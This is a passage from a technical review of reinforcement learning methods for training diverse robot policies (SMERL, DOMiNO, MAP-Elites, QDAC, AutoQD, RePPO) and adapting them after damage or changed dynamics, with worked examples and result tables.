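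In an independent test, Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022) trained several methods on simulated robots, then changed gravity or the strength of one leg's motors (*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*). SMERL beat the simple sum of rewards when the changes were small. On a four-legged robot, it led by more than 20% of the maximum return when motor strength changed by less than 25%. When the change exceeded 60%, the simple sum did as well or better. The results for gravity were similar. At a quarter of normal gravity, SMERL and the related reinforcement learning methods lost at least 60% of their return.

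A change of appearance could be worse, because all the behaviours share one network and an unfamiliar image might disrupt them all at once, as the red ball disrupted the Breakout policies. Kumar and colleagues did not test this. A reviewer noted the lack of experiments with images and suggested a more realistic test, with a robot in a house where the furniture moves between episodes.

Alternatives are also harder to find in some tasks than in others. *Trajectory First* (2025) observes that most research on diverse policies has used walking and navigation in open space, where different strategies are relatively easy to find. When a robot handles objects, many different movements may leave an object in place, and then a small change may suddenly move it. The reward for variety then gives the agent little guidance.

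### Fallbacks that are not good enough in training

SMERL discards route C because its return in the nominal forest is too low, even though C is the only route that no tree can block. The theory has the same limit because it requires the best policy after the change to be near-optimal before the change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this limit by applying increasingly strong forces to Walker2d. As the force grew, the policy that was best under that force did worse in the original environment, and SMERL's return under the force fell. A repertoire therefore offers least protection when a robot needs a way of moving that is clearly inferior under normal conditions. For instance, a two-legged robot with a damaged leg might have to hop, but if hopping is normally much slower than running, SMERL's training would not encourage it.

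Raising ε admits more fallbacks, but in the paper's half-cheetah tests, an allowance of 10% gave more robust behaviours than 20% or 30%. The agent still had only five behaviours, and a larger allowance let each one have a lower return. The comparison used a single seed, so it can't establish a general rule.

The threshold can also prevent the agent from finding a good solution. Chalumeau and colleagues placed a four-legged robot in front of a trap made of three walls, which it had to go around to make progress. SMERL never found the way around, and its best return was about 450. The simple sum of rewards eventually did, with a median best return of about 940. The simple sum probably succeeded because it rewards new behaviour from the start, while SMERL rewards it only after the agent is already doing well.

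In games with several players, a limit on lost return like SMERL's can exclude strategies worth knowing. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, point out that different stable outcomes of a game can have very different payoffs. A strategy that earns much less than the best one may still be worth knowing because another player could force the outcome it belongs to.

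### What the user still has to choose

SMERL removes the need to list training perturbations, but the user still has to set ε, α and the number of behaviours. A reviewer asked how to choose ε without test environments. Kumar and colleagues had tuned it on the half-cheetah with an obstacle, so their reply offered no method for an engineer who cannot create perturbed test environments. That engineer would have to guess a value or assume that 10% suits the new task.

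These settings also affect one another. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) tested SMERL's switching rule with a different measure of variety, on a simulated robot that had to stand. With careful tuning, the rule produced behaviours that were both good and varied, but the best weight for ten behaviours produced no variety with other numbers of behaviours. Adding a few behaviours to cover more possible changes may therefore require tuning the weight again.

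More behaviours also require more trials, some of which will go badly. The published procedure runs every behaviour once, even if the first one works. With a force of 300 on the half-cheetah, this includes running policy 4, which scored −1,238.7. A bad trial only takes time in simulation, but it could make a physical robot fall, which is why Kirk and colleagues prefer policies that work without practice in the new environment.

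The trials must also be informative, so the agent needs a reward or some other measure of success in the changed environment, and the change has to last long enough for each result to remain valid. One episode per behaviour can mislead if returns vary a lot by chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing the trials with a more sophisticated search, but a robot that breaks during its first trial can't use the behaviours it hasn't tried.

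## Other ways to train a set of different, good policies

SMERL uses a discriminator to measure whether behaviours differ and a return threshold to keep them good. Other methods define difference and maintain quality in other ways.

### Randomness within one policy

An agent can vary its behaviour without a repertoire, because a single policy can choose its actions partly at random. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which includes the SAC algorithm, encourages this by maximising

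$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

where 𝓗 is the entropy of the policy's choice of action and α sets how much that entropy is worth. The task reward is the only protection for quality.

In the forest with three routes, if the only choice is at the fork, the best policy under this objective takes each route with a probability proportional to e^(return/α). With an α of 1, it takes A in 72% of crossings, B in 27% and C in 1%. With an α of 4, the shares are 47%, 36% and 17%. Raising α from 1 to 4 lowers the average return in the nominal forest from 9.68 to 8.95, but if a tree blocks A, 53% of crossings avoid the tree instead of 28%.

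Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that randomness helps a memoryless agent that must keep trying until it succeeds, for the same reason it helps in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing task. They also prove that maximum-entropy training is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the reward.

For example, suppose one action normally earns a reward of 2 and another earns 1. An adversary who knows the policy can cut either reward by up to 0.69, but only by raising the other. Always taking the better action guarantees about 1.31, and choosing between the two with equal probability guarantees 1.5. The maximum-entropy policy with an α of 1 takes the better action 73% of the time and guarantees 1.62, the most any policy can.

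#### The theorem for changed dynamics

A later paper extends the result from rewards to dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that for episodes of T steps with positive rewards and an α of 1,

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}} J(\pi; \tilde p, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\big(J(\pi; p, \bar r)\big)$$

The left side is the policy's worst result, including the entropy bonus, over a set of altered dynamics. The right side depends only on the training dynamics p, so the agent can maximise it without meeting any altered environment. However, it must train on a different, more pessimistic reward:

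$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$$

The logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily. A drop in reward from 1 to 0.01 lowers the logarithm by as much as a rise from 1 to 100 increases it. The second term favours states in which the outcome of an action is already uncertain, because these are harder for an adversary to exploit.

The set contains all the dynamics p̃ that satisfy

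$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \iint \frac{p(s' \mid s_t, a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t, a')}\, da'\, ds'\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The ratio is large when an outcome that was likely in training becomes unlikely. The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many, up to a total of ε. If the agent has finitely many actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so the guarantee covers more disturbances when the policy is more random.

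This guarantee does not apply to the reward the agent trains on, and calculating the pessimistic reward requires knowing the dynamics unless outcomes are equally random in every state. The bound may also be far below the true worst case. Eysenbach and Levine do not know how their set relates to the sets normally used in robust control, and they acknowledge that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to those.

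The theorem also doesn't cover a tree that blocks a path completely, because an outcome that was possible in training then has zero probability, which makes the ratio infinite. The guarantee is better suited to noisier motors or a shift in where a robot's foot lands than to a new wall.

In experiments, maximum-entropy policies nevertheless coped with some changes to their tasks. When pushing a puck to a goal, a policy trained without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit an added barrier, while a policy trained with the bonus, using SAC, took many routes and often got around it. In another test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst shift in the hole's position. Both kinds of policy coped with small shifts, only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones.

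Maximum-entropy training with a large α did at least as well as two adversarial methods when the robots' masses changed, but small values of α gave much less protection. When the puck was moved partway through an episode, only the policy with the largest α withstood the larger disturbances. Adding the same amount of noise to every action of an ordinary policy works less well. In a navigation task, such noise got the agent around a new obstacle but also pushed it into penalized areas, whereas the maximum-entropy policy acted precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

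Randomness alone still leaves room for improvement, since SMERL matched or outperformed SAC in all of Kumar and colleagues' tests.

### Keeping average behaviour apart

DOMiNO, the method introduced by Zahavy and colleagues, compares policies by their average *features*. In the main experiments, these are the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. Write φ(s,a) for the features at one moment and ψᵢ for their average under policy i. The method looks for n policies that solve

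$$\max \;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \ne i} \lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \ge \alpha v^* \;\text{ for every } i$$

where vᵢ is the value of policy i, v* is the optimal value, and α is now the fraction of that value each policy must keep. Only the distance to the nearest other policy counts, so a policy can't make up for being a near-copy of one neighbour by being far from the rest.

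To pursue this with ordinary reinforcement learning, DOMiNO gives policy i an extra reward of

$$r_i = \varphi(s,a) \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_{j^*})$$

where j* is its nearest neighbour. Suppose the features record whether each foot of a two-legged robot is on the ground. One policy has its left foot down 70% of the time and its right foot 30%, and its nearest neighbour has each foot down half the time. The difference is (0.2, −0.2), so the first policy earns 0.2 for a moment on its left foot alone and loses 0.2 for a moment on its right. Training pushes it further towards hopping on the left foot.

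SMERL switches its reward for variety on or off at a threshold, but DOMiNO gradually adjusts the balance between that reward and the task reward. The weight on a policy's task reward rises when the policy's value is below αv* and falls when it is above. One policy trains on the task reward alone and provides a running estimate of v*, so the task doesn't have to be solved beforehand. With an α of 0.9, the ten policies for a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand on both legs, stand on either one, spread their legs and stamp.

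Zahavy and colleagues then altered the robot's body or dynamics in five ways, including a recurring motor failure. They ran each of the ten policies for ten episodes, kept the best one and measured its return over 40 more. The chosen policy did about as well as a single ordinarily trained policy when the changes were small, and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much return when they were large. These ratios don't show how much of its original performance the policy kept, because twice a very low return can still be low.

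The tests also included ten policies trained without a reward for variety, a fixed mixture of the two rewards, and SMERL's switching rule. The switching rule had difficulty matching DOMiNO across all the changes. All the methods that rewarded variety used DOMiNO's measure, so the tests compared ways to balance quality against variety and did not evaluate SMERL's discriminator.

### A grid of behaviours

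SMERL and DOMiNO both discard behaviours that fall too far below the best return. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method from 2015, keeps a behaviour as long as no better policy behaves in the same way. It relies on a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy does, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground. The algorithm divides the range of possible descriptors into cells and then repeats these steps:

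1. Make a new policy by altering one or more stored policies.
2. Run it, and record its return and its descriptor.
3. If the matching cell is empty, store the policy there. If the cell already holds a policy, keep whichever has the higher return.

*Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this amounts to solving a separate optimisation problem for every cell. Policies compete on quality only within their own cell, so a slow hop is not discarded in favour of a fast run. In the forest, a descriptor that records the route would keep C, which SMERL discards. This makes grids attractive for robots that may need an otherwise inferior way of moving after damage.

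The grid needs much more memory as the descriptor gets longer. With ten intervals per foot, a two-legged robot needs 100 cells and a four-legged one needs 10,000, and each cell may hold a complete neural network.

QDAC, the method from *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, replaces the grid with one network that takes the desired descriptor z as an input. For example, z = (0.1, 0.6) instructs a two-legged robot to have its first foot on the ground 10% of the time and its second foot 60%. For every z, the network learns to maximise its return while keeping its average features within a distance δ of z. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future features. A learned weight λ, between 0 and 1, combines them:

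$$(1-\lambda)\,V(s,z) \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert (1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,z) - z \rVert$$

Here V is the estimated return and ψ is the discounted sum of future features, which the factor 1 − γ turns into an average. If the robot isn't behaving as instructed, λ rises and training concentrates on the instruction. Once it does, λ falls and training concentrates on return. Like MAP-Elites, QDAC sets no minimum return, so the robot can learn to walk backwards even when the task rewards walking forwards.

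The researchers tested QDAC and QDAC-MB, a version that also learns a model of its environment, in five altered environments. The strongest competitors included DOMiNO and two methods that evolve collections of policies, PPGA and DCG-ME.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid facing hurdles | QDAC-MB cleared higher hurdles than any other method |
| Humanoid with a failing knee motor | PPGA did best, but QDAC still earned over 5,000 with no control of the knee |
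| Four-legged robot under altered gravity | QDAC did not adapt, and QDAC-MB came slightly behind PPGA and DOMiNO |
| Two-legged robot on altered friction | PPGA and DCG-ME did marginally better than QDAC |
| Four-legged robot with a wall in its way | QDAC did best |

These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The wall test also allowed further training, in which a second policy learned when to use each behaviour, so unlike the other tests, it was not few-shot.

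### Different weights and no reward for variety

Policies may also differ in ways that have no effect on performance until conditions change. *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer, 2021) gives the example of an agent with redundant sensors. Two policies can do equally well while relying on different sensors, but if one sensor becomes noisy, only the policy that relies on it performs worse.

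Their method trains two sets of network weights, θ₁ and θ₂, along with every mixture of them:

$$\theta = z\,\theta_1 + (1-z)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le z \le 1$$

In each episode, the agent draws z at random and uses the resulting network. Training maximises the average return over all values of z, minus a penalty, cos²(θ₁, θ₂), that discourages the two sets of weights from pointing in the same direction. The agent is rewarded only for the task, which protects the quality of every policy on the line more directly than adding a bonus for variety would. However, the method does not guarantee useful variety, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

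In a changed environment, the agent tries evenly spaced values of z and keeps the best. The table gives average returns over all altered versions of four tasks when the agent tries ten policies. The third column is for a method that adds DIAYN's reward for recognisable behaviour to the task reward.

| Task | Single policy | Task reward plus DIAYN | Line of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 16 versions | 7,697 | 9,680 | 10,589 |
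| Ant, 15 versions | 3,338 | 3,759 | 4,031 |
| Procgen, 3 versions | 11.09 | 11.45 | 16.38 |
| CartPole, 6 versions | 143.4 | 168.1 | 149.9 |

The comparison gave DIAYN an advantage, because Gaya and colleagues tuned its weight on the test environments but kept their own method's weight fixed. They also trained separate policies and picked the best one for each test. This did worse than their method despite needing several times as much training data, so the gain did not come only from having more attempts. CartPole was an exception, probably because an agent can balance the pole equally well at different places along the track, which suits DIAYN's reward for visiting different states.

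The line's policies were easier to tell apart in unfamiliar conditions. Given a trajectory from one of five policies, a classifier identified the right policy 82% of the time in the training environment and 87% of the time in altered ones. For policies trained with DIAYN's reward, accuracy in the training environment was 100%, but those policies adapted less well on most tasks. How easily policies can be told apart in training is therefore a poor measure of how useful the set will be later.

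### The problem of choosing a descriptor

A hand-made descriptor requires a list of the ways behaviour should vary instead of a list of perturbations. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) argue in *AutoQD* that writing such a list takes considerable knowledge of the task, becomes harder as tasks grow more complex, and limits the search to differences that somebody thought of.

The new list may still be easier to write, because engineers usually know a robot's body better than its future surroundings, and one descriptor can help with many changes. For example, a set of gaits that put weight on different feet could help with a weak motor, a broken joint or a missing foot, even if nobody had listed these faults. Researchers have used such repertoires to help damaged robots walk again.

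However, the same gaits may all depend on one sensor, which a record of foot contacts would not reveal. More fundamentally, no descriptor calculated from behaviour in the nominal environment, whether a person or an algorithm designed it, can distinguish two forest policies that differ only in what they would do at a fallen tree.

Some differences between policies are also dangerous. *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot that needs several ways of walking over rough ground, where rolling along the ground would also count as a different behaviour. Trying unpredictable behaviours on real hardware could cause serious damage, and requiring each policy to reach a minimum return does not prevent this unless the reward penalises dangerous behaviour.

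#### Learning the descriptor

AutoQD constructs its descriptor from data, starting from a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. It applies many randomly chosen cosine functions to every visited combination and averages the results. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proved that with enough functions and samples, the distance between two policies' averages approximates an established measure of the difference between their occupancy measures.

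These averages have too many dimensions to divide into a grid, so AutoQD reduces them to the few directions in which the stored policies vary most, giving more weight to policies with high returns. It then uses a successor to MAP-Elites to search for new policies, and periodically recalculates the descriptor as the collection grows.

One way to score the learned policies is to place them in a grid based on hand-made descriptors and add up the returns in the filled cells. On all six simulated robot tasks, AutoQD scored higher by this measure than a search that used the hand-made descriptors directly. An adaptation test on one task, BipedalWalker, varied the friction or the robot's mass over a range of values and measured the area under the curve of the best policy's return.

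| Method | Changed friction | Changed mass |
|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 1,430 | 296 |
| Aurora (learned descriptor) | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM-Aurora (learned descriptor) | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES (varied population) | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-made descriptor | 30 | 13 |

The hand-made descriptor failed almost completely here, whereas the three learned ones performed similarly to each other. By one measure of variety, the collection based on the hand-made descriptor contained the equivalent of only 1.6 distinct policies, compared with 12.2 for AutoQD. Although that measure closely resembles the one AutoQD uses in its search, the low figure suggests that the hand-made descriptor failed because its collection had few alternative policies. The test covered a single task, so it doesn't establish that hand-made descriptors usually fail.

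A learned descriptor can also emphasise the wrong things. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many ways of sliding slowly forward through small joint movements, but these received little reward. On Walker2d, it concentrated on the feet and missed behaviours that lift the whole leg. The hand-made descriptor gave a better combination of quality and variety on both tasks.

Zahavy and colleagues had already tried DOMiNO with learned features taken from inside the agent's own network. Policies trained to differ in those features scored 1.01 for variety in the raw observations, compared with 1.21 for policies trained to differ in the observations themselves. The modest loss makes the approach promising for agents that learn from images, where differences between individual pixels mean little.

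#### Restricting the differences

Xu and colleagues leave a person in charge of which differences to encourage. Their method, Diversity in Regulation (DiR), trains policies one at a time. For each finished policy, a network learns to guess the action that policy took from partial descriptions of the states before and after it. Policy number k then receives

$$r_t + \frac{\alpha}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} -\log T_i\big(a_t \mid f(s_t), f(s_{t+1})\big)$$

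where T_i is the guess based on policy i and f removes some information from the state. The new policy earns more for an action that its predecessors would probably not have taken.

The filter f controls how the policies differ. If it removes nothing, the two states nearly determine the action, so the policies have little room to differ. If it removes everything, the reward encourages different actions all the time. In the experiments, f hid information about leg movements, so policies could earn the bonus by moving the legs differently to produce the same body motion.

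The researchers trained ten policies per method and tested each for 20 episodes in every altered environment. With a broken foot joint, the Walker robot earned an average reward of 1,342 with DiR and between 1,006 and 1,016 with the other methods that trained several policies. With a broken hip joint, the Ant robot earned 2,534 with DiR, 2,148 with SMERL and 2,222 with ten independently trained policies. DiR had no clear advantage on the one-legged Hopper. When the sensors on Ant's second leg failed, DiR earned 1,295, less than any alternative.

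The ten independent policies also earned a higher return than SMERL on a Walker with a broken leg (2,868 against 2,308). Different random seeds can therefore produce useful variety without any special reward, as the handovers between simulated robots also indicated. The tests measured returns in simulation and did not count dangerous behaviour, so they only indirectly support the claim that regulated differences are safer. An engineer must still decide what the filter should hide.

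#### Repulsion without a grid

In October 2026, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the cost of large grids. Their method, RePPO, trains a small population of policies that repel one another. It builds on the objective

$$\sum_{i} f_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j \rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

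where fᵢ is the quality of policy i, bᵢ is its behaviour descriptor and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Two policies of quality 1 are worth 2 together if they behave very differently, but only 1 if they behave identically. Repulsion is strongest between good policies, so the population doesn't gain much by spreading out among bad ones.

Optimizing the exact objective can make a policy worse at its task in order to move it away from the others. This made training very unstable, so RePPO keeps the weight on task performance fixed and caps the strength of the repulsion. On four simulated walking tasks, its 32 policies combined quality and variety better than those of any other method tested. In the Atari game Seaquest, every independently trained policy stayed near the sea floor. In four of five runs, RePPO found a policy that operated just below the surface and outscored all the independently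 trained ones.

The researchers also trained groups of five language models to solve mathematics problems, using descriptors for the amount of Python code, self-checking, mathematical notation and formatting in a solution. For models based on Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier correctly identified which member had written a solution in 82% of cases, compared with 41% for independently trained members. The models' average accuracy fell only from 42.3% to 41.3%.

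But the members differed mostly in presentation, such as whether they wrote in itemised lists or plain prose, and their problem-solving strategies varied little. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to the hand-designed descriptors and see a need for learned ones. RePPO makes it practical to train varied populations of large networks, but it does not show which differences would help if the task changed. The main experiments did not test the populations in altered environments.

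### No comparison with domain randomisation

None of the main comparisons in these papers includes a policy trained with domain randomisation. Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with adversarial methods and ordinary reinforcement learning. The tests of DOMiNO, QDAC, AutoQD, DiR and the line of policies compared them with other methods for producing variety, and most also included policies trained without a reward for variety.

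The omission was partly deliberate, because these researchers were mostly studying agents that train in a single environment. Gaya and colleagues note that a student driver doesn't practise on many cars before getting a licence. Xu and colleagues raise the familiar objections about choosing the training conditions and overly cautious policies, but did not measure either drawback against their own method.

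The missing comparison matters only to engineers who can alter the training environment, because they must choose between training ten policies in one environment and training one policy in many. A useful experiment would give both methods the same amount of computation and test them on changes that the randomised training had left out, as Cha and colleagues did with springy joints. It would also count the trials needed after a change. Choosing among ten policies took 100 episodes in the DOMiNO tests and 200 in the DiR tests, whereas a policy trained with domain randomisation can be used immediately.

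## The view that the agent should adapt after deployment

After deployment, a SMERL agent decides only which of a few behaviours to use. Other methods leave more for the agent to do at that stage. In some, the agent tests behaviours in the changed environment until it finds one that works. In others, it uses its memory of recent observations to work out what has changed and adjusts its actions as it goes.

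### Searching thousands of gaits

Running every behaviour once, as SMERL does, takes too long with a large repertoire. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, which chooses among about 13,000 gaits after testing only a few. The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and used a depth camera to estimate its speed.

The gaits come from a simulation of the intact robot. Each has 36 parameters, but the behaviour descriptor has only six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. With five possible values per leg there are 15,625 cells, and a search of the MAP-Elites kind looks for the fastest gait in each. This takes millions of simulated gaits, but engineers need to do it only once per robot design. After damage, the robot proceeds as follows:

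1. It treats the simulated speeds as uncertain predictions.
2. It picks a gait with a high predicted speed, a very uncertain one, or some balance of the two.
3. It walks with that gait and measures the speed.
4. It corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar gaits.
5. It stops if some measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

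Step 4 uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs. After one trial of gait x with measured speed y, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for another gait x′ is

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x') = \mu(x') + k(x, x')\,\big[y - \mu(x)\big]$$

where k is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 m/s from a gait and measures 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.12, while one with a similarity of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.25 drops only to 0.23. The robot therefore abandons a whole family of gaits after one bad trial and tries something quite different.

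Cully and colleagues tested the robot intact and with five kinds of damage, counting a makeshift repair. They ran each condition 40 times. The table compares median speeds after adaptation with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
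| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four unrepaired kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. The paper's headline figure is under two minutes, but the slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. The method also worked on an eight-jointed robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage. The arm usually recovered in less than 30 seconds.

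The map is essential to this speed. When the researchers applied the same kind of statistical search directly to the 36 gait parameters, it found no working gaits. The choice of descriptor made little difference, since six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63 gave similar results, although a person still had to write the list.

The map also has to remain somewhat informative after the damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) criticises methods that adapt the controller directly because they often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the earlier simulation. It favours having the robot learn a new model of itself, which copes with larger changes but needs more data. *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a benchmark for damaged soft robots that uses no map, to separate the search's contribution from the map's. Each search method is given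 the same ordinary gait and nine trials, with a reset before each.

### Learning the repertoire on the robot itself

Intelligent Trial and Error needs a simulator, though the simulator doesn't have to model damage. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, which doesn't need a simulator. URSA extends QDAC, in which a single network takes the desired descriptor as an input. It uses data from the robot's own movements to learn a model of how the robot moves, then trains the policy largely on runs generated by that model. A four-legged Unitree A1 robot learned its repertoire this way from 5 hours of movement.

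A second network compresses the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers that serve as the descriptor. The user must still choose which measurements the network receives and define a set of safe states, such as those with the body upright. Training penalises behaviours that leave this set. People also had to return the robot to its training area whenever it wandered out.

The researchers disabled single joints or whole legs and used Intelligent Trial and Error to choose among URSA's behaviours. They compared URSA with a single policy trained in a similar learned model, and with DOMiNiC, a method that learned eight behaviours and required them all to be near-optimal. URSA did best in five of nine simulated damage cases and three of five real ones, although the real results come from only two runs. In one real run with a failed back-left leg, the robot recovered within eight trials.

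However, DOMiNiC did better than URSA when whole legs failed in simulation. This weakens the argument that a near-optimality requirement removes the fallbacks a badly damaged robot needs. If that were the main problem, URSA should have had its largest advantage there. Grillotti and colleagues point out that URSA's behaviours share one network, and that some of them depend on the same legs. URSA also spends training time on behaviours that barely move the robot. The two methods also differed in the number of behaviours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-optimality requirement, but it does show that removing the requirement is not enough to produce useful fallbacks.

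### When each trial changes the next one

Benchmark trials often start from a clean position, but a robot that has lost a leg in the field starts each trial wherever the last one left it, perhaps tilted or sliding. Kim (2026) studied this case in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot with permanent damage in which a leg came off, its lower half broke off, or its joints locked. The robot had 24 candidate gaits and at most ten trials, each beginning with a 0.75-second test.

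Kim's method, PGRR, predicts how well each gait will hold up over continued walking and penalizes uncertain predictions. The table compares it with two alternatives over 108 tasks. Quality combines speed, direction, energy use and stability, and a score of 1 matches the intact robot. The middle column averages quality over the recovery period, including the trials and the final gait.

| Comparison | Final gait | Whole recovery | Very poor final gaits |
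|---|---|---|---|
| PGRR minus search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error | +0.106 | +0.044 | −27.8 points |
| PGRR minus no adaptation | +0.086 | +0.009 | −17.6 points |
| Search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error minus no adaptation | −0.020 | −0.035 | +10.2 points |

The last row is the difference between the other two. On average, the older kind of search did slightly worse than leaving the gait alone. This doesn't refute Cully and colleagues, because Kim's version had 24 gaits instead of 13,000 and always used all ten trials. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain them.

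The harm that trials can do is clearer with locked joints, because the robot still walks tolerably and can get worse while it experiments. With no adaptation, its average quality over the recovery period was still 0.418, compared with about 0.10 after losing all or part of a leg. PGRR found a better final gait for the locked leg, but quality over the whole recovery fell by 0.035, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

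PGRR also based its predictions on 1,944 simulated runs with the same three kinds of damage on the other legs, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error does not need such runs. PGRR's success is therefore partly evidence for listing perturbations in advance.

### One action that reveals the change

A robot may not need separate trials if its ordinary movements already show what has changed. The simplest case is a single quantity x, such as how far a pole leans, that the agent wants to keep near zero with a correction u:

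$$x' = 1.2x + bu$$

x grows by 20% per step without control input. The unknown b is either 1 or −1, as with a motor that may be wired backwards.

A policy without memory might use a fixed rule, u = kx. Then x′ = (1.2 + bk)x, so x shrinks only if 1.2 + bk lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.2 and −0.2 if b is 1, and between 0.2 and 2.2 if b is −1, so no single value of k works for both.

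An agent with memory that starts at x = 1 can try u = 0.5. The next state is 1.7 if b is 1 and 0.7 if b is −1, so one action reveals b. The agent then applies u = −2.04 if b is 1 or u = 0.84 if b is −1, which brings x to zero. Doing nothing at first would not have revealed b, because x would have risen to 1.2 either way.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a related example, x′ = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Again no fixed k works for both. However, a rule that uses only the previous state does:

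$$u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$$

In either system, x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step. The agent never has to work out which system it is in.

That shortcut fails when the sign of b is unknown. If the rule adds up past states with fixed weights that sum to S, stability requires 1.2 + bS < 1, so S must be below −0.2 for one system and above 0.2 for the other. No fixed weighted sum can meet both conditions, however many past states it includes. A longer memory helps only if the policy uses it to infer b and then acts differently in each case, which a neural network can learn to do.

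Fujinami and colleagues study weighted sums because finding the best of all possible rules is generally intractable. They prove that ordinary gradient-based training converges to the best weights for a set of randomly drawn systems if the systems are similar enough and the starting rule already stabilises all of them with reasonable performance. They find such a starting rule by gradually lengthening the memory. The similarity condition may be stricter than necessary, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

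### Rapid motor adaptation

A walking robot has many unknowns instead of one, and it has to deal with them before it falls. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, split the problem between two networks, both trained in simulation:

1. The simulator varies friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. One network compresses 17 true properties of the situation into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with those numbers as an extra input.
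2. A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 0.5 seconds of states and actions. During this training, the robot walks using the network's own estimates, including bad ones, so the data contain stumbles as well as good walking.
3. On the real robot, where nobody knows the 17 properties, the second network updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

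The estimate is possible because a joint doesn't move exactly as the policy commands, and the difference depends on the load, the ground and the motors. The table gives success rates in simulation, on ranges slightly wider than those used in training.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation without the eight numbers | 62.4% |
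| Estimating the 17 properties themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the second network switched off | 52.1% |
| Finding the eight numbers through trials | 41.7% |

Rapid motor adaptation closed about 80% of the gap between domain randomisation and full knowledge. The last row is a rare direct comparison between inference and trials, but the test heavily favoured inference because conditions changed about once a second on average, so whatever the agent learned from a trial was soon out of date. Trials have a better chance when the change lasts, as with a broken leg.

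The real 12 kg robot had trained with payloads of up to 6 kg, but it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. With the second network switched off, it mostly stayed upright under heavy loads but didn't move forward. With that network on, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down outdoor stairs in 70%, although it hadn't trained on stairs. The indoor figures generally come from five trials per task.

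### Longer memories

Estimating physical properties directly worked poorly in *RMA*, but it has worked in a more recent system for a narrower set of changes. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the range of each joint and the weight of the robot's trunk. The network detected sudden changes within 0.4 seconds. A real Unitree Go2 kept walking with one leg fully locked and with an extra 5 kg, while policies that did not adapt failed. Training had included both kinds of change, with up to 7 kg of extra weight.

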